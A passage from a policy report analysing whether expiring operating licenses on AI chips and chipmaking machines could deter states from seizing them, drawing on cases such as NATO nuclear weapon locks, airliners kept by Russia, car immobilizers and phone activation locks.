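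The closest thing to a test of a cutoff came in June 2026, though it involved AI models instead of chips. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew the order on June 30, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the standoff at 18 days. A state holding seized chips would lose about 2% of their value from an interruption that short.

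The comparison is imperfect because the order hurt an American company and its American customers, which created pressure at home to withdraw it, and because no foreign government had taken anything. After a seizure, much of the American public would probably want the government to keep refusing renewal. Still, the episode shows that a government can impose a cutoff on national security grounds and drop it within weeks.

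### Pressure on the licensor

The license's greatest weakness is that a state that cannot unlock the chips can try to make the licensor unlock them. A host state has several ways to do this.

The host can prevent the operator's foreign engineers and their families from leaving, and it can threaten to reduce energy supplies or investment. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies. The host can also restrict the use of military bases. A president who needed Emirati airfields during a war with Iran might regard signing some license files as a minor concession, especially if the chips belonged to private companies.

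The licensor can easily reverse a lapse by renewing the license, so a captor can bargain for renewal. If American missiles had destroyed the cluster, the captor would have nothing to bargain for. But ordinary customers would not accept a lock that destroyed the chips on expiry, because they need to be able to recover from a late renewal. Aarne and Petrie discuss a different arrangement, in which blocs of states could disable much of each other's AI computing through operating licenses. They do not expect the blocs to use this veto regularly, and they value it partly as leverage in negotiations. Such leverage is less useful for deterrence, because a captor can hope that the licensor will trade it away.

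Refusing to renew the licenses could be harder if hospitals and banks depended on the chips. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers on March 1, banking services, payment platforms and consumer apps went offline across the region, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. In Abu Dhabi, residents reach health care and other government services through TAMM, a platform that CSIS says G42 built with Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the computing behind such services runs on ordinary processors, which would keep working after a lapse, but anything that depended on large AI models would stop if it had no other accelerators. A captor could also move essential services onto the licensed chips so that the licensor would be blamed for the harm.

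Because each license applies to one chip, a licensor could renew only a few. If hospitals needed 2,000 of 100,000 accelerators, renewing those would raise the share the state retains by at most two percentage points, even if the state secretly used them for something else. Running such services on separate, unlocked machines from the beginning would be better still.

Short licenses also limit the damage from a concession. A licensor could renew the licenses for one week in exchange for the release of detained engineers, then let them lapse again. With three-month licenses, one renewal would give the state about an eighth of the chips' value.

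Deterrence also depends on whether the licensor could be pressured into renewing the licenses. A manufacturer with staff and customers in the host state is exposed to commercial pressure, and a government has alliances to protect. Petrie's proposal that several parties sign each license, meant to guard against stolen keys, would also force the captor to win over more than one of them. The benefit may be modest, however. If each of three parties had an independent 30% chance of giving in and two signatures were enough, the captor would still have a 22% chance of success. Requiring all three signatures would lower this to about 3%, but any single party could then cut off an honest customer by refusing to sign. If all three parties were American, one decision by the US government might also lead them all to sign.

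Congress could pass a law forbidding license renewals while the rightful operator was not in control. A president could then truthfully tell the captor that the decision was not the president's to make. But the president would also lose the option of making small concessions, including the one that might free the engineers.

### How a license could make things worse

In a crisis, the threat of non-renewal could hasten the seizure it was meant to prevent. If the licensor announced that it would issue no more licenses after Friday, an undecided host would have a reason to seize the chips on Thursday. Staggered renewals remove the advantage of choosing a particular day of the month, but not the advantage of seizing the chips before renewals stop. The extra weeks of use would matter mainly to a government with a single urgent project.

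A deadline also affects what the state does with the chips. With four weeks left, it will choose work it can finish in that time over running a public service. If the license expires after a set number of days, the state will run every chip as hard as it can and neglect maintenance. A license that instead limits the amount of computation, as O'Gara and colleagues propose, removes this incentive, because running the chips harder only uses up the allowance sooner.

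The license may also lead the state to turn to theft. Stolen model weights do not expire, and a government might obtain them without openly breaking with Washington. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that spying on most AI companies requires only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Theft of the license-signing keys would weaken deterrence more, because the licensor may not know about it. The state would then expect to keep nearly all of the chips' value while the licensor believed that the license still protected them.

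An operating license could also make the threat of punishment less credible, if American officials treated the lock as a substitute for sanctions. Yamashita explains that, in Snyder's theory, a capacity for denial can either strengthen or weaken the credibility of that threat. In the first row of the table, the license prevents a seizure when C is 60. If the state expected a milder response because the chips were locked, and C fell to 40, its gain of 44 would exceed the cost and it would seize the chips. Washington would therefore need to make clear that a seizure would bring other consequences besides the lapse of the license.

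### Arbitration, insurance and withheld exports

Companies have also long relied on investment treaties for protection against expropriation. These treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against the host government before international arbitrators, which adds to C. As of 2025 the United States had no such treaty in force with the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, although a company can sometimes get treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in another country. The London arbitration clause in Microsoft's agreement with G42 does not by itself bind the Emirati government.

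Arbitration also commonly takes several years, about as long as the chips keep most of their value, and collecting the money can take longer. The former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won $50 billion in arbitration in 2014 and were still trying to collect it a decade later. An operating license would lapse within days or weeks, leaving the chips idle. The lapse could also encourage a settlement, because a government gives up little by returning idle chips. Treaties usually set compensation at the market value just before the seizure, so a later lapse should not reduce the owner's award.

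Political risk insurance compensates the owner after a loss but does little to deter seizure, except when a government-backed insurer takes over the claim and pursues it with more diplomatic influence than a company has. Just Security assumed that war insurance for data centers in the Emirates would cost 0.5% of capital spending a year, or $150 million a year for the $30 billion Stargate UAE. Seizure is a different risk. Kobrin counted forced divestments at a rate of about 0.3% a year. At that rate, the expected loss on the same site would be $90 million a year. A license that prevented half of such seizures would reduce that loss by $45 million a year, and insurers might eventually charge less to cover locked chips. Unlike insurance, the license would not compensate the owner if deterrence failed.

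The threat to withhold future exports is the strongest existing deterrent in the Gulf. In 2025, Just Security listed retracting or limiting export licenses as one possible US response to a breach of the Gulf agreements. The threat may weaken with time. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that foreign buyers may turn to substitutes and that export controls reduce revenue for the companies subject to them. CSIS considers China a viable alternative supplier for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, though with less advanced technology.

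If Washington has already stopped chip deliveries for another reason, it can no longer deter seizure by threatening to stop them. An operating license adds most in that situation, because it still affects chips that have already arrived. It adds much less while deliveries continue and the host wants more, since the prospect of losing the next generation of chips is usually enough to deter seizure.

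## What happened when other lockable property was taken

There is no known case of a government seizing AI chips that needed an operating license. But governments, soldiers and thieves have taken other property that its owner or supplier could disable or stop supporting. The most useful cases involve cars, phones, Ukrainian farm machines and airliners stranded in Russia. American nuclear weapons stationed with allies are also a useful case, although no ally ever took one.

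### American nuclear weapons in allied countries

In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in NATO countries for allied forces to use in a war. American soldiers had formal custody of the weapons but sometimes little actual control over them. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, recalled that members had toured NATO bases and found "just a token custody on our part."

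Turkey worried them most. In a declassified 1960 memo (National Security Archive, 2019), the committee's staff warned that leaders of an army coup might seize poorly protected weapons. They also said that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had nearly ordered the weapons out of Turkey twice during that year's coup. Norstad denied it and said his headquarters had only reviewed its routine evacuation plans.

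During the tour, Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands. Holifield said the lock was meant to guard against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt." According to the memo *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a task force that reviewed the weapons during the Berlin crisis of 1961 judged the protection of weapons for American units adequate but wanted stronger custody of those meant for other NATO forces. President Kennedy sent allies no more weapons until there were plans to install locks, as the National Security Archive recounts.

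Kennedy ordered the locks, which became known as permissive action links, in June 1962 through the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American units, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to pay for the locks. The basic device, an electromechanical lock, kept a weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this device, so technicians would fit a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

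A memo attached to the order, by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, lists four things such a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

1. stop a deranged individual
2. satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis
4. make the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them by force

Wiesner expected the available equipment to do well on the first and third. He wrote that the fourth could not be fully achieved until engineers had developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

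Fear of seizure by host forces was therefore an important reason for the locks, and probably the original one. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin also gives control over allies as the original motivation (Bellovin (2004)). But when Kennedy gave the order, the first locks served their other purposes better than they protected against host forces. This bears directly on Premise 3, that a state could not restore the chips at a tolerable cost. Wiesner's 1962 reasoning is the same as the case for tamper-responding enclosures around chips. Later permissive action links were much stronger, and Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end." Outsiders cannot check the designer's claim because the designs are secret.

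The generals raised an objection that also applies to chips. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that American troops might be unable to use their weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield said that one base's link to Norstad's headquarters ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

The locks came closest to a test in July 1974. Greece's military government organized a coup in Cyprus on July 15, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and hosted American nuclear weapons. A Pentagon history, the OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, records that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave an order concerning aircraft in Greece and Turkey and air-defense missiles in Greece, but censors have blacked out the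 order. A 2005 report by Hans Kristensen, an independent expert on nuclear forces, probably supplies the missing part. It says that the United States removed its bombs from Greek and Turkish aircraft on alert and put them into storage. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries "had been secured."

American officials worried again in 1975, after Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey and Turkey had begun closing American bases. Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government that there had been a "mistake" and then flying the weapons out. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that a couple of Turks had already wandered into what were presumably the storage areas. The American officer in charge could open fire if cut off from the outside world. Turkey made no move against the weapons.

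American officials evidently did not think that locks alone were enough, since they moved weapons in one crisis and considered removing them in the next. The case otherwise provides little evidence about Premise 4, that the prospect of getting something useless deters seizure. The locks, the armed guards or the value of the alliance may have deterred Greece and Turkey, or the two countries may never have wanted the weapons.

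Bombs and chips also differ in ways that matter for a lock. A few aircraft can carry away a country's stock of bombs, but nobody can evacuate a large data center overnight. A bomb stays locked until someone enters the code, so a captor can't use it, but a captor can use a chip until its license runs out. However, a chip lock can fail occasionally and still do its job, because one unlocked chip would give a government almost nothing, whereas one unlocked bomb would give it a nuclear weapon.

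### Airliners that Russia kept

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing about 500 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, from foreign companies. Western sanctions forced the companies to end the leases. They recovered some planes that were outside Russia, but on March 10 the Russian government banned the export of aircraft. A few days later it let the airlines register foreign-owned planes in Russia.

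The planes had no digital lock, but each needed a certificate of airworthiness, which resembles an operating license because it remains valid only while an outside authority is satisfied that the plane is safe. Many of the leased planes were registered in Bermuda, whose regulator suspended their certificates on March 12 because it could no longer check their safety. This had little effect inside Russia, because a plane can physically fly without a valid certificate. Russia issued its own certificates, and the airlines kept flying the planes at home and to countries that would not impound them. A state that seizes chips cannot replace an operating license so easily, because the chip checks the licensor's signature.

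Boeing and Airbus also stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts and technical support. Some foreign buyers of the American F-35 fighter now worry about a similar dependence. Reuters calculated from customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts still reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, largely through intermediaries. The airlines' passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but recovered to about 112 million by 2024.

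The strain has since become easier to see. In June 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at 11 Russian airlines were not flying, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant reported in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). These airlines carry more than 90% of the country's passengers. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) links the groundings to the difficulty of getting parts and maintenance. The count includes planes that the airlines did not take from lessors, and all airlines ground some aircraft for maintenance. But even if all of these groundings were due to sanctions, four-fifths of the fleet was still available after more than four years.

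The headline of Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) is gloomier. Russia wanted to lease the planes with crews and maintenance, and Ethiopia had already refused, according to Tescan's *Rusia a cerut unei mici țări asiatice să-i închirieze avioane* (2026). Russia is clearly short of planes if it has asked two countries for them. But "falls apart" seems too strong, because Aeroflot, the largest Russian airline, plans to keep its Boeing and Airbus single-aisle jets until 2030–35, according to ch-aviation's *Aeroflot to retain Boeing, Airbus narrowbodies until 2030-35*.

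For chips, the Russian case matters most to Premise 2, that a lapsed license would remove most of the value, because it shows how much a determined state keeps when there is no lock. The four-fifths of the airliners still flying after four years is close to the 80% or 90% of a fleet's work that a capable state might get from unlocked chips without parts or support. A shortage of parts would protect chip owners less than airliner owners, because most of a chip's value is gone in four years. An airliner can fly for 25 years, so Russia still loses a great deal when a shortage grounds a fifth of the fleet in four years.

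The case is also relevant to Premise 4. Boeing and Airbus had suspended support about a week before the export ban, so when the Russian government decided to keep the planes, it knew what it would lose. Knowing this could hardly deter it, because returning the planes would not have ended the sanctions. An operating license would still have reduced what it gained by keeping them.

The lessors claimed on their insurance. Six of the claims went to a five-month trial in London over 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). Eighteen Russian airlines had leased them, and most of the aircraft were still in Russia carrying passengers, as the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted.

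Each lessor had one policy for war risks and another for everything else, so the court had to decide who had caused the loss. The "all risks" insurers would pay if the airlines had kept the planes as a commercial decision, and the war-risk insurers would pay if the Russian government was responsible. In June 2025 the judge ruled that the lessors had lost the planes on March 10, 2022, the day of the export ban, and that the war-risk insurers were liable. If a company such as G42 or Humain kept chips at a Gulf site and the government published no order, the same question could arise and be harder to answer.

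AerCap (2025), the largest lessor, announced an award of about $1 billion. It had sought roughly $2 billion under its all-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). In March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed three groups of insurers to challenge the ruling, including on whether the planes were a "total loss", as 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal* explains. A separate set of claims, under the Russian airlines' own policies, was due for trial in late 2026 and will depend on Russian law, according to the law firm Stewarts.

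These judgments compensate the owners but take nothing from Russia, and the first came 39 months after the loss. If chips lose 3% of their value a month over a 48-month working life, a state holding an unlocked fleet would have obtained 90% of the fleet's value by then.

In September 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap $645 million for 17 of the seized aircraft and five spare engines. The payment gave Russian airlines clear ownership, so the planes could fly abroad without the risk that a foreign court would impound them. A seized chip never needs to leave the country, so its captor would have no similar reason to settle.

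### Farm machines from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported on May 1 that they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million in total, including combine harvesters that cost $300,000 each. The dealership tracked some of the machines by satellite to a village in Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. The new holders could not start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

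The machines then sat on a farm near Grozny. CNN's source, a businessman in the area, believed the holders had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and pointed out that the machines would bring in some money even if sold for parts. No later report appears to show whether the consultants succeeded.

They had a reasonable chance. Vice had reported in 2017 that American farmers were buying cracked John Deere software from Eastern Europe to repair their own tractors. In August 2022 a hacker known as Sick Codes showed that a person with physical access could take full control of the computer behind a Deere tractor's touchscreen. The demonstration shows only that the electronics were not especially hard to attack, because it did not involve a remotely disabled machine.

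Melitopol is the only case in which people took property, a lock disabled it, and the outcome became public. The case supports Premise 2, at least for the first weeks, and counts against Premise 4. The soldiers either did not know about the lock or did not care, and the dealer still lost the machines.

The lock at Melitopol worked only if a command reached the machines, and the same is true of the chipmaking equipment in Taiwan that suppliers can reportedly disable from abroad. If the looters had first removed the antennas, they might have driven the harvesters away in working order. An expiring license needs no command, so it would do better against a captor who had prepared. But AI chips are worth far more than the harvesters, so captors would put far more effort into breaking the lock. Spending a million dollars to unlock the harvesters would have used up a fifth of their value, while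 a billion dollars is only about a twentieth of the price of half a million accelerators. It is also unclear whether the soldiers were acting for the Russian state or for themselves.

### Engine immobilizers

The best measurements of deterrence come from ordinary theft. An engine immobilizer prevents a car from starting unless a chip in the key sends the right code. The European Union required one in every new car from 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser: A Non-Starter for Car Thieves* (2016), the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used this rule to estimate the device's effect on car theft in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008.

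Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that fitting immobilizers to all new cars halved the probability of theft on average, even after counting the additional thefts of older cars by thieves who could no longer start the new ones. They compared theft rates by model and year of manufacture. Owners and manufacturers are more likely to protect the models that thieves prefer, which would bias a simple comparison of cars with and without immobilizers. The rule requiring immobilizers largely avoids this problem, because it applied to every new car regardless of the risk. The devices cost about €1,500 per prevented theft, much less than the harm done by a stolen car.

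In the United States, where no such rule applied, Hyundai and Kia left immobilizers out of many cheaper models. Only 26% of their 2015 models had one as standard, compared with 96% for other manufacturers, according to the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute. Videos showing how to start the unprotected cars spread on social media from about 2021, and the rate of theft claims for the two brands rose roughly tenfold between 2020 and 2023. Thieves responded quickly once they knew which cars were easy to steal, and this supports the part of Premise 4 about knowledge.

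Immobilizers were less effective against professional thieves than against joyriders. The criminologist Rick Brown found that in Britain they reduced joyriding more than thefts in which the owner never got the car back. Professionals can get around an immobilizer by towing the car away, stealing its keys or buying special equipment. A government seizing chips would be much more like a professional thief than a joyrider.

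Determined thieves also found ways around car locks. Many newer cars unlock and start when the key is nearby, and thieves learned to relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house to an accomplice beside the car. Recorded car thefts in England and Wales rose by more than half in the decade after 2013, partly because of this method.

Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege found a deeper flaw in the immobilizers themselves. They worked out how to recover the secret key of Megamos Crypto, a cipher several large carmakers used in their immobilizers, by listening to the radio exchange between car and key. Volkswagen obtained a court order in 2013 that delayed publication for two years. Carmakers could choose another cipher for future models, but they had no easy way to repair the millions of cars already on the road. A flaw in the licensing mechanism of chips that had already been seized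 would also be hard to repair.

### Activation locks on phones

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. A person who erases a locked iPhone cannot set it up again without the owner's password. The lock depends on Apple's servers roughly as a licensed chip depends on the licensor, except that an iPhone needs Apple's approval only after someone has erased it.

A group of American and British officials who had campaigned for such locks published early figures in 2014. They compared the six months before the introduction with the six months after it:

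| City | Apple phones | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (robberies) | 38% fewer | 12% more |
| London (thefts) | 24% fewer | 3% more |

Samsung's phones provide a rough comparison because they did not yet have an equivalent lock in general use. If robberies of iPhones would otherwise have risen by 12% in San Francisco, the lock reduced them by about 45%, and the same calculation for London gives 26%. Both figures are probably too high, because some thieves may have switched from Apple to Samsung, which would raise the Samsung numbers and exaggerate the lock's effect. The officials also had a cause to promote, and the design is much weaker than that of the Dutch study and cannot separate the effect of the lock from that of changes in policing or fashion.

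Officials reported further falls in early 2015, including a halving of smartphone thefts in London. California then required new smartphones to come with a lock switched on by default, and other manufacturers adopted similar features.

Some thieves adapted by posing as Apple in messages to victims and asking for their passwords. Others watched a person type the passcode in a bar before taking the phone, then used the passcode to change the account password and turn off the lock. Apple responded in January 2024 with an optional delay on such changes. Thieves could also sell locked phones for their screens and other components, until Apple extended the lock to some parts later that year.

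By then phone theft in London had grown again. Police recorded about 80,600 stolen phones in 2024, compared with 28,600 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China. Nearly all modern smartphones have an activation lock, so a stolen phone evidently still has some value to an organized buyer despite the lock.

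A seizing state would probably gain less from parts than these buyers do, because the license disables the accelerator, which is the most valuable component. Passcode theft is a better parallel. Thieves found it easier to get the owner's passcode than to break Apple's cryptography, and a state might similarly steal the licensor's signing key or pressure the people who hold it.

### How the cases compare

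| Property | Did the lock work? | Did the taker know of it beforehand? | Could the taker find substitutes? | Was the taker a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No known test | Host governments probably knew | Hardly | No taker; the fear was of host forces |
| Airliners | There was no digital lock, and Russia replaced the certificates | Yes, it knew that support had stopped | Parts through intermediaries, but few other planes | Yes |
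| Melitopol machines | Yes at first; the final outcome is unclear | Apparently not | Yes, other machinery | Soldiers, perhaps for themselves |
| Cars | Mostly, until thieves had better tools | Usually | Yes, older cars | No |
| Phones | Mostly, but parts kept some value | Increasingly | Yes, at first | No |

Of the kinds of property considered here, only the two taken solely by thieves have measured evidence of deterrence. A thief who wants to resell a car gains little if it does not run, has no laboratory, and can look for an easier car nearby. A government can pay engineers for years and has no police force to fear. In the condition for seizure, rV + B > C, the thief's B is close to zero, so lowering r is often enough to deter him. A government's B, which includes leverage, may be large. The 50% reduction in car theft in the Netherlands therefore cannot serve as an estimate for states,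 and is probably too optimistic.

The shift of theft toward unlocked property may carry over better to chips. Car thieves turned to older cars, and phone thieves seem to have turned to other brands. A Gulf government that wanted computing power and had both locked and unlocked clusters on its territory would presumably take the unlocked ones. For several years, the first locked clusters would stand near older ones without licenses. An American company might protect its own new chips while making a neighbor's old ones a more likely target.

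The airliners are the only clear case of a state keeping foreign commercial property on a large scale, and they had no working lock. The farm machinery taken from Melitopol did have a lock, but it may not have been taken by a state. In no case can outsiders observe a state deciding whether to seize property that it knew had a lock.

Cases where nothing was seized cannot fill this gap, because they do not show why. The nuclear weapons in Turkey stayed under American control through a coup and an arms embargo, but there are several possible explanations. Locked chips would pose the same problem even after years of use. At Kobrin's rate of forced divestment, about 0.3% a year, twenty unlocked clusters would have a 55% chance of going ten years without a seizure. The same result for twenty locked clusters would therefore be very weak evidence that the licenses had deterred anyone.

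## Captured fabs and clusters in a Taiwan conflict

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, many analysts put the chance of an invasion in the next decade at 10% or more. Even 10% is about 1% a year, higher than the estimated risk of outright expropriation in the Gulf. An invading army could capture installed clusters, finished chips awaiting shipment, unfinished wafers (the silicon discs on which manufacturers build chips), and the chip factories, known as fabs. Operating licenses could protect the clusters and finished chips but would do little for the wafers and nothing for the fabs.

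### How many chips Taiwan makes and how many it runs

In May 2024 a senior vice president of TSMC said the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). Taiwan made around 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that TSMC still made almost all advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data. They also saw no alternative of similar scale to its advanced packaging, the step that joins an accelerator to its memory. TSMC's share is somewhat larger than Taiwan's because the company also has fabs abroad and began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025.

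Taiwan runs far fewer AI chips than it makes. In May 2025 Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn announced a supercomputer with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, a fiftieth of the number the Emirates may import in a year. There appears to be no public count of the AI chips installed on the island.

### Installed clusters

A captured cluster in Taiwan would be in much the same position as one in the Gulf, except that the attacker would be China, a major chip power. Even a well-made silicon lock might have only an even chance of withstanding its attack. Spending $1 billion once to develop that attack would hardly be worthwhile for 10,000 chips alone, but it might be if China could also use the attack on smuggled chips or finished stock.

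The licensor would probably have some warning, because an invasion force takes weeks to assemble and is visible by satellite. Once warned, the licensor could issue shorter licenses, so that little time would remain on them if the force landed.

China might begin with a blockade and cut the submarine cables that carry most of Taiwan's internet traffic. Licenses could then lapse while Taiwan still held the chips and perhaps needed them for its defense. Satellite links would help, because renewals require little data. One round of requests for 10,000 GPUs with the silicon lock comes to about 100 megabytes, which a 1 megabit per second link could send in under 15 minutes. Keeping a signing key in Taiwan would remove the need for a link, but China might capture the key. For the few machines that Taiwan's armed forces depend on, it may be better to leave out the lock and plan to destroy the machines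 by hand.

China would not decide whether to go to war based on 10,000 GPUs, so a license on these clusters would do little to deter an invasion. Its main use would be to deny China the computing power after an invasion.

### Finished chips awaiting shipment

The stock of finished chips awaiting shipment may well be larger than any cluster on the island. Suppose Taiwan finishes 5 million accelerators a year and each waits two weeks to ship. About 190,000 would be in warehouses at any time. At $42,000 each, they would be worth about $8 billion.

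A new chip that has never received a license would not start, so whoever seized a stock of finished chips could use none of them as long as the lock held. This requires that the chips leave the production line locked and that the signing keys are outside Taiwan.

The manufacturer has to run every chip to test it, which complicates locked delivery. A test mode that ignores the lock would be the simplest solution, but the engineers on the test floor would know how to use it, and an invader could learn it from them or their manuals. Testing the chips under very small licenses would be safer. Under Petrie's firmware design, a license for 10^12 clock cycles, a thousandth of the sample license, would last about ten minutes. The test floor would then depend on a constant supply of licenses from abroad, so a broken cable could halt shipments.

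The protection from a firmware lock also depends on when the factory writes the manufacturer's public key into each chip. If it does this near the end of production, an invader who captured chips before that step could write in its own key. With Petrie's silicon lock, the key is part of the circuit, so every finished chip has it.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which concerns international agreements, lists a check at the fab that new chips contain the required governance mechanisms. The same check could confirm that chips are locked before they leave the production line. China would still have a strong reason to try to break the lock, because a $1 billion effort that unlocked 190,000 chips would cost only about $5,000 per chip.

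### Unfinished wafers

An advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab. If Taiwan makes 5 million accelerators a year, the wafers in progress at any time would be enough for about 1.25 million. The wafers are unusable until finished, and another company's fab could hardly finish them, because its machines and recipes differ. Their chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce this memory.

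The lock's protection depends on how complete the wafer is. Fabs build the transistors first, then add the wiring in layers on top. If an invader could run the fab and captured wafers with transistors but no wiring, its engineers could design new wiring that bypassed the security blocks. Chipmakers already correct design errors by changing only the wiring layers. Wafers with finished wiring would contain a working silicon lock. A firmware lock would protect few wafers at any stage, because the factory installs the firmware later.

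### The fabs themselves

Anyone who can run a fab can make chips without a lock. China could use its own designs instead of removing the lock from Nvidia's. TSMC manufactured chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, until American export controls ended the arrangement in 2020.

Protection for a fab therefore has to come from its machines, its materials and the foreign companies that support it. The most important machines are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China, and Ansari rates such restrictions on equipment as deployable today. But they do not stop an invader from capturing machines already sold, and by 2024 TSMC had bought more EUV systems than any other company.

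#### Remote shutdown

On May 21, 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The story, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. The full text, which TechCentral republished, adds that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion and that the shutoff applied to EUV machines. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

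Two days later a lawmaker asked Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about the report. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," Wu replied, as Bloomberg reported. He was talking about internet-connected machinery in general, so his reply suggests that a shutdown is possible but does not confirm that ASML has built a way to do it. Neither company appears to have confirmed the capability since.

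A shutdown command works only if it reaches the machine, and the sender might have little time. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told McKinney and Harris that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion of Taiwan in 14 hours (*Broken Nest*, 2021).

#### Servicing and parts

The same unnamed people told Bloomberg that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, but did not say how quickly. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself under joint service contracts, so a captor might keep the machines running longer if local staff cooperated.

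In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) accept that such a machine could help China develop individual components faster. Former ASML engineers had reportedly already helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by studying older machines. But Gilli and colleagues argue that having a machine does not provide the experience, suppliers and maintenance skills needed to run the technology competitively. Thousands of interdependent processes must stay within tolerances often smaller than an atom, and a small error in temperature or alignment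 can spoil the chips.

This argument is weaker for Taiwan than for a single smuggled machine. An invader would capture whole working production lines, along with their records and perhaps many of the people who ran them. It would still lack ASML's engineers and the foreign suppliers of parts and materials.

How long a modern fab can run after all support ends remains uncertain. The closest thing to a test would be ending support for the older machines ASML has sold in China. In 2024 Evertiq reported that the Dutch government was considering not renewing ASML's licenses to service them, which might severely disrupt production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In May 2026 the Dutch trade minister was still answering lawmakers' questions about whether an American bill, the MATCH Act, could stop ASML from maintaining machines already in China (Sjoerdsma, 2026).

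#### An expiring authorization for machines

Nobody appears to have proposed a time-limited operating license for chipmaking tools. Aarne and Petrie come closest, suggesting that various machines be locked to a single chip design in the factories that would make the security processors for their treaty scheme. A representative of an international body would have to authorize each machine before it could produce a different design. This would stop an invader from switching to its own designs, but the machines could keep making the authorized chip indefinitely.

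Under an expiring license, ASML, perhaps together with the Dutch government, would sign a permission for each EUV machine every week, and a machine without a current permission would stop. They would have only hundreds of permissions to manage, compared with millions for chips, and engineers already visit the machines regularly. The lock would have to resist a state willing to spend a great deal to break it on each machine.

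The benefit could be large. In the earlier illustration, a captor would get about 830,000 accelerators if it kept Taiwan's fabs running for two months, but about 96,000 if the machines stopped after a week. Both figures are upper limits, since fighting would disrupt production and the captor would run short of foreign memory.

| Way to stop a captured fab | Works if communications are cut? | Can production resume later? | Main weakness |
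|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition | Yes, if people or explosives are in place | Only after years of rebuilding | Taiwan opposes it |
| Remote shutdown | No | Yes | The command may not arrive |
| End of parts and servicing | Yes | Yes, after repairs | Nobody knows how long it takes |
| Expiring authorization | Yes | Yes, after repairs | No published design |

An expiring authorization would also create a serious risk in peacetime. Fabs run day and night, so a late renewal could ruin wafers in progress. TSMC would have to accept that a fault at a Dutch company could stop its production.

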